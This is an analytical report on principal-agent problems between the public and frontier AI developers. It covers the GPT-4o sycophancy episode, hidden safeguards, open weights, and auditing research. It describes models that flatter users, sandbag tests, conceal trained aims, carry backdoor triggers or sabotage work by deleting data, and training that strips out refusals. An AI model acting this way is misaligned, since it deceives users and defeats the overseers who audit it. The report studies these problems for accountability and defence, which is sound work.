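# Principal-Agent Problems Between the Public and Frontier AI Developers

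## How agency theory describes the public and AI developers

A principal-agent problem arises when one party, the principal, relies on another, the agent, whose interests differ from the principal's and who knows more about the work. Economists developed the theory mainly in the 1970s to study insurers and policyholders, landowners and sharecroppers, and shareholders and managers. It can also describe the public and frontier developers, the few companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. The developer is the agent, and the principal is the public, meaning everyone the developer's models affect, whether or not they use the models or own shares in the company. Most people want AI models that help them and do no serious damage. A developer wants this too, but it also wants revenue and a lead over its rivals, and it knows far better than anyone outside the company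 how carefully it tested a model before selling it.

The public never hired AI developers, so describing them as its agents is open to some serious objections. This report uses that description as a working assumption because it leads to specific predictions about what will go wrong and which remedies will help, and these can be compared with events.

### What the principal cannot see

*Moral hazard and observability* (Holmström, 1979) uses the example of a repairman who services a machine. The owner sees when the machine breaks down but not how thoroughly he worked. She can infer little about his work from the breakdown, since a well-serviced machine can fail early and a neglected one can run for years. If she pays a flat fee, he loses nothing by skimping. If she pays him by how long the machine runs, he bears the risk of failures he could not have prevented, and a cautious person wants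 extra money for that. In the paper's numerical version, the best available contract yields half the effort she would get if she could observe the work and pay for it directly, and the machine runs half as long on average. This loss arises because she cannot observe the work, even though nobody in the example is dishonest.

The literature distinguishes three gaps of this kind, which LaCroix (2026) sets out for readers in AI in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*. Hidden action, also called moral hazard, is conduct that the principal cannot observe. The owner cannot see whether the repairman opened the casing, and the public cannot see how many weeks a developer gave its testers. Hidden information is what the agent knows and the principal does not, such as a crack the repairman noticed in a bearing, or a developer's test result showing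 that its model gives useful help with a cyberattack. (Economists often call this "adverse selection", though that term is narrower and covers what the agent knows before the two sides make a deal.) An unverifiable fact is one that both parties know but neither can prove to a court or regulator. The owner may have watched the repairman rush and still have no evidence to show a judge. Disclosure can close the gap in hidden information, but it does little for unverifiable facts, where it matters more who has the power to decide.

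LaCroix adds that conflicting interests are neither necessary nor sufficient for a principal-agent problem. They are not sufficient because a principal who knows everything the agent knows can, in theory, write a contract that makes even a selfish agent serve the principal's interests. In the standard models, an agent who fully shares the principal's aims uses its extra knowledge on the principal's behalf, so no problem arises. LaCroix's claim that conflict is not necessary rests on a different case, in which a well-meaning agent acts against the principal's wishes without realising it. AI developers could plausibly do this, because their models affect many people who agree on little.

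### What the arrangement costs

*Theory of the Firm* (Jensen and Meckling, 1976) gave the standard account of agency costs. It defines an agency relationship as a contract under which a principal engages an agent to perform a service and gives the agent some authority to make decisions. Agency cost has three parts. The first is the principal's spending on monitoring, which includes budget limits and operating rules as well as observation. The second is the agent's spending on bonding, which means guaranteeing that it will not harm the principal or ensuring compensation if it does. The third is the residual loss, the harm that results because the agent's decisions still diverge from the principal's interests after both have done all the monitoring and bonding that is worthwhile. This loss is almost never zero, because past some point another dollar of monitoring prevents less than a dollar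 of harm. For the public, agency cost therefore includes inspectors' salaries, the business a developer gives up by limiting itself, and the harm that still occurs.

Jensen and Meckling wrote that agency costs arise in any cooperative effort, even one without a clear-cut principal and agent, such as the writing of their own paper, so the theory may apply to the public and AI developers. They also warned against treating a firm as a person with motives. They saw it as a legal fiction in which many people's conflicting aims reach some balance, with agency problems of its own at every level of management. "The developer wants" is thus shorthand for the outcome of a contest among executives, investors and staff, some of whom may side with the public. In the case Jensen and Meckling studied, investors who expect managers to waste money can offer less for the shares, which gives the managers a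 reason to accept monitoring. Many of the people whom an AI model could harm never buy anything from its developer, so they can't put pressure on it by paying less.

Holmström's 1979 paper identified exactly which information is worth having. Suppose the machine's owner could learn one thing besides the time of the breakdown, such as which component failed. Call the outcome *x*, the extra signal *y* and the agent's action *a*. Holmström proved that *y* allows a contract that leaves both parties better off if and only if it carries information about *a* that *x* does not. The signal is worthless exactly when the joint probability of outcome and signal splits into two factors, f(x, y; a) = g(x, y) × h(x; a), because the action then appears only in the factor without *y*. Even a very unreliable signal has some value if it is informative and costs nothing to collect and use, though the theorem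 does not establish how much. *The informativeness principle without the first-order approach* (2018) describes Holmström's theorem as what economists regard as the most robust result in the study of moral hazard, and extends it to cases that his mathematical method did not cover. For the public, the theorem means that a patchy test report or a brief spot check is worth having if its content depends on how carefully the developer worked, but a safety statement is worthless if careful and careless developers would publish it in the same words.

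Rewards can also do harm when they cover only part of a job. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmström and Milgrom, 1991) uses the example of teachers who are paid by their pupils' test scores. They will teach what the test covers and neglect curiosity and clear writing, which no test captures well. The argument applies wherever tasks compete for the same attention: the harder it is to measure one task, the weaker the reward should be for the others, and in some cases a fixed wage is better than any bonus. A principal can encourage the unmeasured task by rewarding it or by making the competing task less attractive, which rules and prohibitions can also do. In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) said that the oil company BP's pressure on its exploration arm for measurable results likely contributed to the spill in the Gulf of Mexico, since a small delay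 in repairing a backup part seems to carry almost no risk. AI developers face a similar imbalance, because customers and investors can count users, revenue and benchmark scores and see who released first, but can hardly measure how thorough a safety test was. The public does not set those rewards, so it cannot simply reduce them as an employer could.

### How developers train, test, release and update a model

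A frontier model is a neural network, a very large set of numbers called weights that a computer combines with an input to produce an output. To set the weights, the developer first runs enormous quantities of text, code and images through the network while a program gradually adjusts them so that the network gets better at predicting what comes next. This takes weeks or months on thousands of specialised chips. The resulting model can continue almost any text, but it does not reliably answer questions or refuse dangerous requests, so the developer trains it further. The developer supplies examples of good answers. It also has people or other models judge which of two answers is better, and adjusts the weights towards the preferred one. It also sets tasks with checkable results, such as programming problems, and reinforces the attempts that succeed.

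The developer knows what data went into training a model, what instructions the raters received, which behaviour earned rewards, and what alarming habits appeared partway through and seemed to vanish after more training. Outsiders see little beyond the finished model's behaviour.

Developers test a model during training and more intensively before release. Staff measure what it can do, including whether it could help someone build a weapon or break into a computer network, and they try to provoke it into behaviour that it should avoid. They may also test versions without safeguards (the filters, monitors and access limits placed around a model) to learn what it could do if the safeguards failed. Sometimes the developer also invites an outside evaluator, an organisation that independently tests models or checks safety practices. The developer usually chooses the tests, the time allowed and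 the standard for a pass. It commonly publishes a summary of the results it chooses to report, often called a "system card". If a model scores low on a test of dangerous skills, readers often cannot tell whether it lacks the skills or the testers did not try hard enough to bring them out. In agency theory, the unpublished scores are hidden information and the testers' effort is hidden action.

Many developers release their best models by selling access through an app or a programming interface, keeping the weights on their own servers and placing safeguards between the user and the model. Others publish the weights, which lets anyone with enough computing power run and alter the model, and the developer cannot take it back. Outsiders can then examine the finished weights, but they still cannot see how the developer trained and tested the model. In either case, the developer may have used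 the model internally well before the public heard of it.

Unlike a repairman, who returns the machine to its owner, a developer that keeps a model on its own servers continues to change it. The developer can train the model further, replace it with another version, rewrite the instructions it receives before each conversation, or loosen a safeguard, all without changing the product's name. It can also study records of many conversations and notice a fault that each user meets only once, while users see only their own conversations. An outside evaluator who tested the model in March may know little about the one people are using in June.

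### Two relations, one above the other

Even the developer, which can read every weight in the model, may not know why the model gave a particular answer or how it will act in a situation that no test covered. This is a second principal-agent problem, between the developer and the model, and most writing that applies agency theory to AI is about it. LaCroix, for instance, treats the AI system as the agent and counts developers, users and affected communities among its principals. On that account, misalignment can come from badly specified objectives, information that the principals lack, or disagreement among the principals.

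The public depends on the developer, and the developer depends on its model. The first relation is the main concern here, and the second matters where it affects what the public gets or can find out. The two relations call for different tools. A company has interests before anyone makes a rule for it, so fines and lost customers can influence its behavior. An AI model, as LaCroix sees it, has no inherent values, only objectives that its makers tried to specify, and the developer corrects it by changing its training.

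Success in the relation between a developer and its model does not guarantee success in the relation between the public and the developer, or vice versa. A shopping assistant might do exactly what its developer trained it to do, which is to steer buyers towards the goods that earn the developer the most. In LaCroix's terms, the model is well aligned relative to one principal, the developer, and misaligned relative to another, the buyers. Conversely, a developer might sincerely put the public first but have a model that starts deleting customers' files in a setting nobody tested. The two relations are also connected, because what a developer learns about its model's faults becomes hidden information in its dealings with the public.

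### What it takes to make care pay

Suppose a developer is about to release a model, and the public can't see how carefully it tests. Careful testing would cost $40 million and would cut the chance that the model does $2 billion of harm to the public from 5% to 1%. Expected harm would fall from $100 million to $20 million, so the testing is worth $80 million to society, twice what it costs. But if the developer pays for none of the harm, through penalties or otherwise, and thinks only of money, it will skip the careful testing and keep the $40 million. Agency theory calls this kind of unobserved choice a hidden action.

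Suppose first that when harm occurs, someone traces it to the model with probability *q*, and the developer then owes damages *L*. A careless developer expects to pay 0.05 × *q* × *L* and a careful one 0.01 × *q* × *L*. Care is worth its $40 million cost only if the difference, 0.04 × *q* × *L*, is at least that much, so *q* × *L* must be at least $1 billion. If tracing is certain, damages of $1 billion are enough, which is half the actual harm. If victims can trace the harm only one time in four, damages must be $4 billion, and at one time in ten they must be $10 billion, more than some developers could pay.

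Suppose instead that an inspector examines the testing itself, catches careless work with probability *m*, and imposes a fine *F* whether or not any harm follows. Careful testing is then worth the expense to the developer once *m* × *F* reaches $40 million. If the inspector catches one careless developer in five, the fine needs to be only $200 million.

The required expected penalty is 25 times larger for damages ($1 billion) than for the fine ($40 million) because careful testing lowers the chance of harm, and therefore of paying damages, by at most four percentage points, whereas it lowers the chance of the fine from *m* to zero. Holmström's 1979 paper describes both schemes in abstract form, with one principal who investigates only after a bad outcome and another who checks at random. He noted that if a check reveals the agent's action exactly and the penalty has no upper limit, even a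 tiny chance of a check is enough. The two schemes can also be combined. Damages of $2 billion with a one-in-four chance of tracing the harm provide half the necessary incentive, and a $100 million fine with the same 20% detection rate provides the rest.

This example assumes an unrealistically good inspector. If she also fined careful developers by mistake 5% of the time, the fine would have to rise to about $267 million, because care would then lower the chance of a fine by only 15 percentage points. As in the teachers' case, if she could count tests but not judge their quality, the developer might spend $5 million on a long list of easy ones, pass the inspection and leave the risk at 5%. Inspection also costs money. Without any remedy, the residual loss is $40 million, which is the $80 million of harm that careful testing would avoid, minus the cost of that testing. An inspectorate that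 secured careful work for $10 million per model would cut the agency cost to $10 million, but one that cost more than $40 million would be worse than the carelessness it prevented.

Hidden information complicates this further, because the developer can estimate the relevant figures better than the regulator can. To set the fine, the regulator has to know what careful testing costs. To decide whether to require that testing, it has to know roughly how likely the harm is with and without it. If harm could be reliably traced and the developer had to pay damages equal to the full harm, the regulator would need to know less, since the developer would weigh $40 million against $80 million using its own knowledge. Courts would still have to establish who caused which harm, and they may be unable to verify some of those facts.

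There are five kinds of remedy for the public's problem. Monitoring lets the public, or someone acting for it, learn what the developer did, through inspectors, outside evaluators or employees who speak up. In the example, it raises *m*. Disclosure addresses hidden information by obliging the developer to publish what it knows, such as test results and accidents. Liability makes the developer pay for harm after the event, and its effect depends on *q* and *L*. Ownership and corporate structure determine who holds control rights, the power to decide whatever laws and contracts leave open, and whether those people have reason to count the public's $80 million as well as the company's $40 million. Self-binding means that the developer commits to limiting its own later choices, at some disadvantage to itself, for instance by promising to stop training a model if certain safeguards are not ready.

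## GPT-4o and what a developer controls after release

OpenAI added GPT-4o to its chatbot, ChatGPT, in May 2024 and removed it in February 2026. During that time, the name referred to several different models. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a review by OpenAI, reports that by spring 2025 the company had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness, each involving new training. OpenAI published the review on 2 May 2025 because its latest update had gone badly wrong.

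### The update that flattered its users

OpenAI began releasing the new version on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The model had become sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. It flattered them, but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from complaints and internal data that something was wrong. Late that night its staff rewrote the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation, which removed much of the problem without changing the weights. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

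The fault came from training. OpenAI combines several signals to score a model's answers, and for this update it added one based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Users tend to approve of answers that agree with them, so the new signal rewarded flattery. OpenAI's early assessment was that this change and several others, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had kept flattery in check. A few days earlier, OpenAI's shorter post *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* had attributed the problem to relying too much on short-term feedback. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* explains more generally that a sycophantic model exploits quirks in the people who rate it, so its answers seem better to them even though they haven't improved.

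OpenAI had some warning before it released the update. Its standard tests looked good and the small group of users who tried the update liked it, but some of its expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, although its published guidelines for model behaviour discourage sycophancy and its staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for some time. It released the update on the basis of the test results and user feedback, despite the testers' concerns, and later described this as "the wrong call".

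People outside OpenAI could not have questioned that decision, because they did not know about the testers' doubts. OpenAI had not announced the update in advance, and it admits that it gave too little detail in its release notes about what had changed. Most of what the public knows about the decision comes from OpenAI's own review, which is unusually candid but contains only what the company chose to include.

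OpenAI promised to announce even subtle changes, to list known limitations, and to hold back a release over bad behaviour even when user tests look good. It still changes models under the same name. In May 2026, OpenAI announced in its *Model Release Notes* an update to GPT-5.5 Instant that made its replies easier to read, with fewer bullet points. Notices like this help, but they can only describe changes the developer has noticed. OpenAI could not have warned users about the flattery in April 2025, because it had not measured flattery.

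### Removal, return and retirement

OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and at the same time began removing GPT-4o and other older models from ChatGPT. The removal surprised even close observers such as the programmer Simon Willison (*The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*, 2025). Business and education customers on the largest plans could keep the old models for 60 days, according to VentureBeat's *ChatGPT users dismayed as OpenAI pulls popular models GPT-4o, o3 and more*. Everyone else lost them when they got GPT-5.

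Many users were upset. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes whose writer credited GPT-4o with helping them through anxiety and depression. On Sunday OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the model would return, and by the following Wednesday it had, as SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI restores GPT-4o access in ChatGPT after user complaints* (2025) reported. It came back for paying subscribers, and Altman promised them "plenty of notice" if OpenAI ever removed it again, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users*.

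On 29 January 2026 OpenAI (2026) gave users 15 days' notice that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February. The company said that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day, and that newer models offered the warmth and creative help that people had missed. If that percentage includes people on the free plan, who could not choose GPT-4o, it understates the model's popularity among those who could. Some organisations kept GPT-4o in their customised chatbots until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. OpenAI also kept it available for the time being to programmers through the API, the interface that lets other software send requests to a model.

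It is hard to say whether OpenAI served its users well. Some relied on GPT-4o for emotional support, and OpenAI had named emotional over-reliance as a safety concern in its review of the April update. A conscientious company might have retired the model sooner or kept it longer. But the decision was OpenAI's, and users could only complain. In August 2025, their complaints led OpenAI to restore access for paying users.

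### The four controls

A developer that hosts a model on its own servers keeps four kinds of control:

- It holds the weights and can train them further.
- It chooses which version answers under a given name.
- It sets the safeguards and instructions around the model.
- It can withdraw the model altogether.

After releasing GPT-4o, OpenAI retrained its weights for the April update, switched users back to an older version, rewrote the model's instructions on a Sunday night, and withdrew the model twice.

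A developer can use most of these controls quickly and without users noticing. The version can even change from one question to the next. GPT-5 launched with a router, a program that sent each question to either a stronger model or a cheaper, faster one, as SiliconANGLE explained. After the complaints, Altman said ChatGPT would start showing which model had answered.

Anthropic, a rival developer, showed in June 2026 how much a developer can do with safeguards alone. It had built a model that was very good at hacking, and released a restricted version, Claude Fable 5, to the general public. Classifiers, separate AI systems that screen requests, would detect questions about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, as well as questions from people trying to copy the model's abilities. A weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, would answer those instead. In its launch post, Anthropic promised to tell users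 whenever this happened.

*Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* pointed out that the launch post did not mention another safeguard, which Anthropic described only in the model's system card. If someone asked for help building a frontier language model, Fable 5 would give deliberately less effective help, and this "will not be visible to the user", in the original wording that Willison (2026) preserved. Anthropic said it worried that Fable 5 might speed up other developers who took fewer precautions. Secrecy has some logic, since an open refusal would prompt a rival to try different wording. But Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reported critics' objection that academic researchers would also get worse answers and have no way of knowing.

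Anthropic reversed the decision late the next day. It now passes such requests openly to a weaker model, and the revision list in its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 includes the change. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher and one of the sharpest critics, praised the quick reversal in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* but wrote that it did not fully repair trust. The public found out about the hidden safeguard only because Anthropic disclosed it. A user who received a deliberately weakened answer would probably have mistaken it for an ordinary bad one.

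### One model under two names

Anthropic's next release shows that a model's behaviour depends on more than its weights. On 1 September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 to everyone and Claude Mythos 5.1 only to vetted partners in areas such as cybersecurity and the life sciences, as Axios reported in *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). The two models have identical weights and differ only in their safeguards, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the pair.

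The safeguards make a large difference to the model's behaviour. In one test with them off, Anthropic gave the model a set of known Firefox crashes, and it turned them into working attacks in 245 of 250 attempts, although the test left out some of the browser's usual defences. Fable 5.1 users cannot get that kind of help. A detector that reads the model's internal activity screens every request, and a second AI system helps decide whether to block the ones it flags. On most interfaces, Opus 4.8 answers the blocked requests instead. Anthropic therefore considers Fable 5.1 no better at hacking than Opus 4.8. Outsiders who tested Fable 5.1's hacking skills would mostly be testing Opus 4.8.

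Written instructions also affect how often a model gives harmful replies. Anthropic sent the model harmful requests in seven languages with its classifiers switched off. The model replied harmlessly 94.67% of the time without a system prompt and 99.53% of the time with the instructions Anthropic uses in its own chat app. The same weights therefore failed roughly eleven times as often without the instructions. Anthropic graded strictly, and many of the failures were replies that discouraged drug use but included too much practical detail.

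These figures also show that a model can change between versions without most users noticing. In the chat app, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 scored almost the same. Without a system prompt, the harmless rate fell from 96.94% for Fable 5 to 94.67% for Fable 5.1. People who use the app would see no difference, but a company that builds a product on the model without a system prompt would get a slightly less safe one.

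Outside researchers have tried to track such changes for years. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) asked two versions of GPT-4, an older model, whether various numbers were prime. Accuracy fell from 84% in March 2023 to 51% in June. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that an earlier version of the test had used only prime numbers. On such a test, a model that switched from nearly always guessing "prime" to nearly always guessing "not prime" would appear to have lost a skill it never had. The study did show that OpenAI's model had changed while keeping the same name, but it could not show why, because the researchers saw only the answers.

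### When the developer publishes the weights

Some developers, such as the Chinese company DeepSeek, publish their models' weights. Once someone downloads a copy, the developer loses most of the four controls over it. The developer can release a better version and ask people to switch, but they may keep using the old one.

Because OpenAI hosted GPT-4o, the flattering version reached ChatGPT's users within two days, and OpenAI was able to remove it for all of them within a few more. If OpenAI had instead released each version for download, people who were happy with the March version could have kept it. But anyone who downloaded the flattering version in April would have had it until they heard about the problem and replaced it themselves, and some never would have.

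Once a developer publishes a model's weights, other people can retrain the model to remove its refusals and run it without the filters the developer recommends. This is the main danger of publishing a model that could help with serious crimes. Retraining can also benefit users. In February 2025 the search company Perplexity released a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had retrained to answer questions the Chinese government censors. DeepSeek's restrictions had applied outside China too, and Perplexity could remove them without asking permission.

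People who use a model hosted by its developer therefore depend on the developer's continuing goodwill and competence, while those who run their own copy depend on how well the developer trained it and on their own ability to run it safely and notice its faults. Because running a large model takes expensive hardware, many people instead use a published model on another company's servers. That company holds the four controls, but users can switch to another host with the same weights, which GPT-4o's users could not do.

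### A test of dependence

One way to see how far a model's good behaviour depends on its developer is to ask which parts of that behaviour would last, and for how long, if the developer changed or disappeared.

| If the developer... | Hosted model | Downloaded copy |
|---|---|---|
| gets a new owner | The owner gains all four controls and could change the model's behaviour within hours | Stays the same |
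| goes bankrupt | Stops when the servers do, unless a buyer keeps it running | Stays the same, but gets no more corrections |
| changes its aims | Could change within hours, perhaps without notice | Stays the same, though later versions may differ |
| stops maintaining it | Treats ordinary users as before, but grows easier to misuse | The same, and its user must supply any filters |

The estimate of hours is based on OpenAI's changes to GPT-4o. OpenAI changed the model's instructions in one evening and took about a day to replace the version that everyone was using. The technology would let a new owner who kept the technical staff move just as fast, though laws, contracts and employees who object might slow the owner down.

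In a bankruptcy, the weights would be among the company's most valuable assets, and creditors would want to sell them. A buyer would not have to keep the safeguards, and might also acquire versions that never had any. Anthropic, for instance, makes "helpful-only" versions of its models during development and uses them for testing. Whether the models kept the good behaviour the public had seen would then depend on who bought the company.

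Neglect takes longer to have an effect. Weights do not wear out, so a model that answers politely today will still do so in ten years if nobody alters it. But its knowledge will become outdated. Fable 5.1, for example, knows little about events after June 2026. Its safeguards against misuse will weaken sooner, because people keep finding ways around them. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June, the UK government's AI Security Institute had already made progress, in a brief trial, towards a method that would defeat the safeguards on almost any request. Anthropic does not expect its classifiers to be perfect, and it keeps looking for such methods so that it can block them. If it stopped, the safeguards would become less effective month by month.

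A hosted model can also become unavailable while its developer is financially healthy. OpenAI retired GPT-4o because it preferred to work on newer models, and Anthropic temporarily suspended Fable 5 in 2026 on government orders.

### Whether good behaviour lasts without the developer

One could object that this overstates the developer's importance. Training puts most of a model's good behaviour into the weights, where it stays. The GPT-4o rollback worked because the older version still behaved as it had before the update. Even without instructions or filters, Fable 5.1 gave harmless replies to almost 95% of harmful requests. On this view, the developer's continuing attention is useful but secondary, and a well-trained model would stay good under almost any owner.

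This is right as long as nobody trains the model further, but an owner who wanted different behaviour would do that, and the evidence suggests that further training often undoes good behaviour easily. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws, using a service that OpenAI sells to customers who want to adapt its models. The retrained model then gave disturbing answers to questions unrelated to code, for instance that AI should enslave humans. It did so about 20% of the time on a set of questions the researchers had selected, while the original model never did.

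Deliberately removing a model's refusals takes even less training data. In *GRP-Obliteration*, Russinovich and colleagues (2026) took 15 published models that refused harmful requests and trained them on a single prompt, which asked for a fake news article that could cause panic. The models became far more willing to help with many other kinds of harm. Most of them were small, and larger models might be more resistant. But anyone with modest equipment can try this on a published model, and the owner of a hosted model could try it at any time.

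Good behaviour can also come back quickly. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found that a few hundred harmless examples were enough to undo the damage that Betley and colleagues had described. This is reassuring if the owner wants a well-behaved model, but it also suggests that such traits shift easily in either direction, so the owner's intentions matter a great deal.

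The best evidence for lasting protection comes from limiting what a model learns. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues removed texts that could help someone make biological weapons from their models' initial training data. The models then resisted attempts to teach them the material, even after further training on 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of related text, but they could still use such information when someone supplied it in a prompt. Filtering data this way gives the public some protection that would outlast the company. It does not make a model honest or stop it from flattering people, because those are matters of behavior rather than knowledge.

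Harmful habits can last too. In an early experiment, described in *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained models to misbehave only when a particular cue appeared, and found that standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) warn that a few insiders at a developer might use such a technique to make a model secretly loyal to themselves. Nobody has shown that this has happened in a frontier model. If it did, the loyalty could remain after the insiders left, and a new owner who did not know about it would acquire it with the weights. The public's protection against this depends largely on whether anyone who did not train the model can find out its actual goals.

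## Experiments on whether outsiders can find a model's hidden aims

Researchers use auditing games to test whether outsiders can find a model's hidden aims. One group trains a model to have a concealed aim or habit, and a second group, which does not know what it is, tries to find it. The first group can score the auditors because it knows the answer, whereas nobody can say what an audit of an ordinary model missed.

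Most later games follow one that Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran in 2025. They trained a model to seek high scores from the system that grades its answers, whether or not the answers deserved them, and then trained it to conceal this aim. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams of human auditors found the aim. Marks and colleagues introduced a technique that makes the model write the human's next message instead of its own reply. A model may learn secrecy mainly in its role as the assistant, so it can reveal its aim when it writes as someone else. They also had the model continue plain text outside the chat format.

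People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic therefore built an AI agent that could replay it many times, described in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025). The agent could chat with the model, search its training data by meaning, and use interpretability tools, which turn a model's internal activity into something a person can read. It found the aim in 13% of attempts, often failing because it stuck to an early guess. When the researchers ran many copies in parallel and pooled their findings, the rate rose to 42%. The data search and the interpretability tools, which someone using a hosted model doesn't have, were key to winning. Anthropic had also developed the agent on this same game, so both percentages may be too high.

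### What each kind of access reveals

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, had already argued that the quality of an audit depends on what the developer lets the auditor see. They distinguish four kinds of access:

- With black-box access, the auditor sends the model inputs and reads its outputs.
- Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probability the model gives to each possible next word.
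- White-box access covers the weights and all internal activity, and lets the auditor train the model further.
- Outside-the-box access covers the training data, code, documentation and the developer's own test results.

One argument against relying on queries is that there are far too many possible inputs to try them all, so testing can reveal a fault but can't rule one out. Queries also test the model together with the filters around it. Someone testing Fable 5.1's hacking skills, for example, would have trouble separating the model's abilities from the effects of its filters. A developer that knows the tests can also train its model to pass them without fixing the underlying fault.

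An auditor with a model's weights can calculate which inputs are likely to make the model fail, and can train it further to see whether dangerous abilities return. If no classifier could tell from the model's internal activity whether a user was liberal or conservative, that would be much stronger evidence that the model doesn't pander to users' politics than examples of its answers to queries. Training records can also reveal shortcuts the developer took.

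*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the minimum for any audit, arguing that its results reflect how the system behaves in practice and that it carries fewer risks than deeper access. The obvious risk of deeper access is that weights or trade secrets leak. To reduce that risk, Casper and colleagues suggest that auditors could run their tests through a special interface while the weights stay on the developer's servers, or work on the developer's premises, as international inspectors do at nuclear sites.

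### How often auditors succeed

Sheshadri and colleagues ran a roughly fair test of these claims. They trained 56 models to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours and not admit to it. An AI agent then investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each attempt, and the researchers counted the attempt as a success if any guess was right.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Access it needs | Success rate |
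|---|---|---|
| None | Chat | 35.5% |
| Summaries from an automated tester | Chat | 30.9% |
| Continuing plain text, with a helper model | Control of the raw input | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with a helper model | Control of the raw input | 53.2% |
| Fixing the first words of the reply, with a helper model | Control of the raw input | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without a helper model | Control of the raw input | 34.5–35.0% |
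| Steering the model towards honesty | Internal activity | 22.3% |

The helper model wrote many varied prompts, ran them and returned the results. Without it, the AI agent used the tools too little or too cautiously. Chat alone was enough to find habits such as flattery, which appear in ordinary replies, but it often failed to bring out behaviours that depend on context. Sheshadri and colleagues give the example of a model with a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. This resembles the secret loyalty that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar worry about.

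Tools that read or alter internal activity did worse than one might expect from Casper and colleagues' argument. On the group of models that was easiest to audit, five such tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On the other groups they made little difference or did harm. Steering towards honesty was the worst, because the steered models often reported faults they did not have, which the AI agent then investigated. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar ranking of methods. One of its models gave advice that fitted the user's gender while denying that it knew the user's gender. Supplying the first words of a confession and letting the model finish the sentence worked better than reading its internal activity.

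Querying was not enough for an ordinary outsider. Cywiński and colleagues call a method black-box if it only feeds text in and reads text out. This includes some methods that standard interfaces do not offer, such as having the model finish the user's message. The 35.5% is closer to what a member of the public could achieve with a hosted model. To get near 58%, an auditor needs the developer's cooperation or a downloaded copy of the weights.

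The strongest support for deeper access comes from a game that the UK's AI Security Institute ran with two partners. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) studied sandbagging, in which a model performs worse in tests than it can. A dangerous model that did this could reach the public with too few safeguards. A team of three or four auditors received five models. Two were sandbagging and three were harmless, though some of the harmless ones had odd habits such as switching languages.

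In the first phase, the team had 160 person-hours and could question the models and read their internal activity, but could not train them. The team judged one model out of five correctly. It was more than 90% confident that each of the three harmless models was sandbagging, and it called one of the real sandbaggers "the only model that should be deployed". A tool that looks for signs of deception in a model's internal activity had flagged that model, but the team did not trust the tool enough to rely on it.

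In the second phase the team had 80 more person-hours and could train the models. Training the sandbagger it had recommended on a single correct answer sharply raised that model's scores, which revealed the sandbagging. The team also cleared one harmless model, but it lost confidence in its correct verdict on the other sandbagger, having run out of time to train that model on the hacking tasks where it underperformed. The team finished with two right out of five, still slightly worse than guessing. Taylor and colleagues think that with more time it would probably have caught this sandbagger and cleared a second harmless model.

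Their later analysis found that training on one correct example of the task was enough to restore the full abilities of both sandbaggers. The same training sometimes improved harmless models too, so a jump in scores does not prove sandbagging. But learning what a model can do may matter more to the public than proving that it was underperforming. Taylor and colleagues recommend this kind of training to developers, but an outside evaluator can do it only if the developer allows it.

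Auditors did best in a game inside Anthropic, where the models made no effort to hide. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage the company's work, for instance by deleting data, and mixed them with two harmless ones. A researcher who conducts Anthropic's real pre-release audits correctly identified all five within two hours, using about 2,100 test conversations generated by an AI agent. The agent's own report and scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Some conversations also incriminated the other two, but the average scores obscured this evidence until a person read the conversations.

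### Who decides how much an auditor sees

In the standard theory, the principal decides how much monitoring to pay for, but here the developer controls how much is possible because it holds the weights, training data and records and can refuse to share them. Casper and colleagues note that a thorough audit could make a developer's products more credible, but they expect developers to limit access unless the law requires otherwise. The public can't infer much from a refusal, because a careful developer might also refuse for fear of leaks.

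How much reassurance an audit can offer depends on the auditor's access. Suppose one model in five has a hidden behaviour of the kind in AuditBench, and the auditor never raises a false alarm. If the audit finds nothing, the chance that the model has such a behaviour falls from 20% to about 14% when the auditor can only chat with the model, and to about 9.5% with the best tool. Neither result rules out a hidden behaviour, yet in both cases the developer could truthfully announce that an independent audit had found no hidden aims. Casper and colleagues therefore want every audit report to state the auditors' access and methods. By Holmström's test, the public can learn little about how open or careful the developer was from a report without those details.

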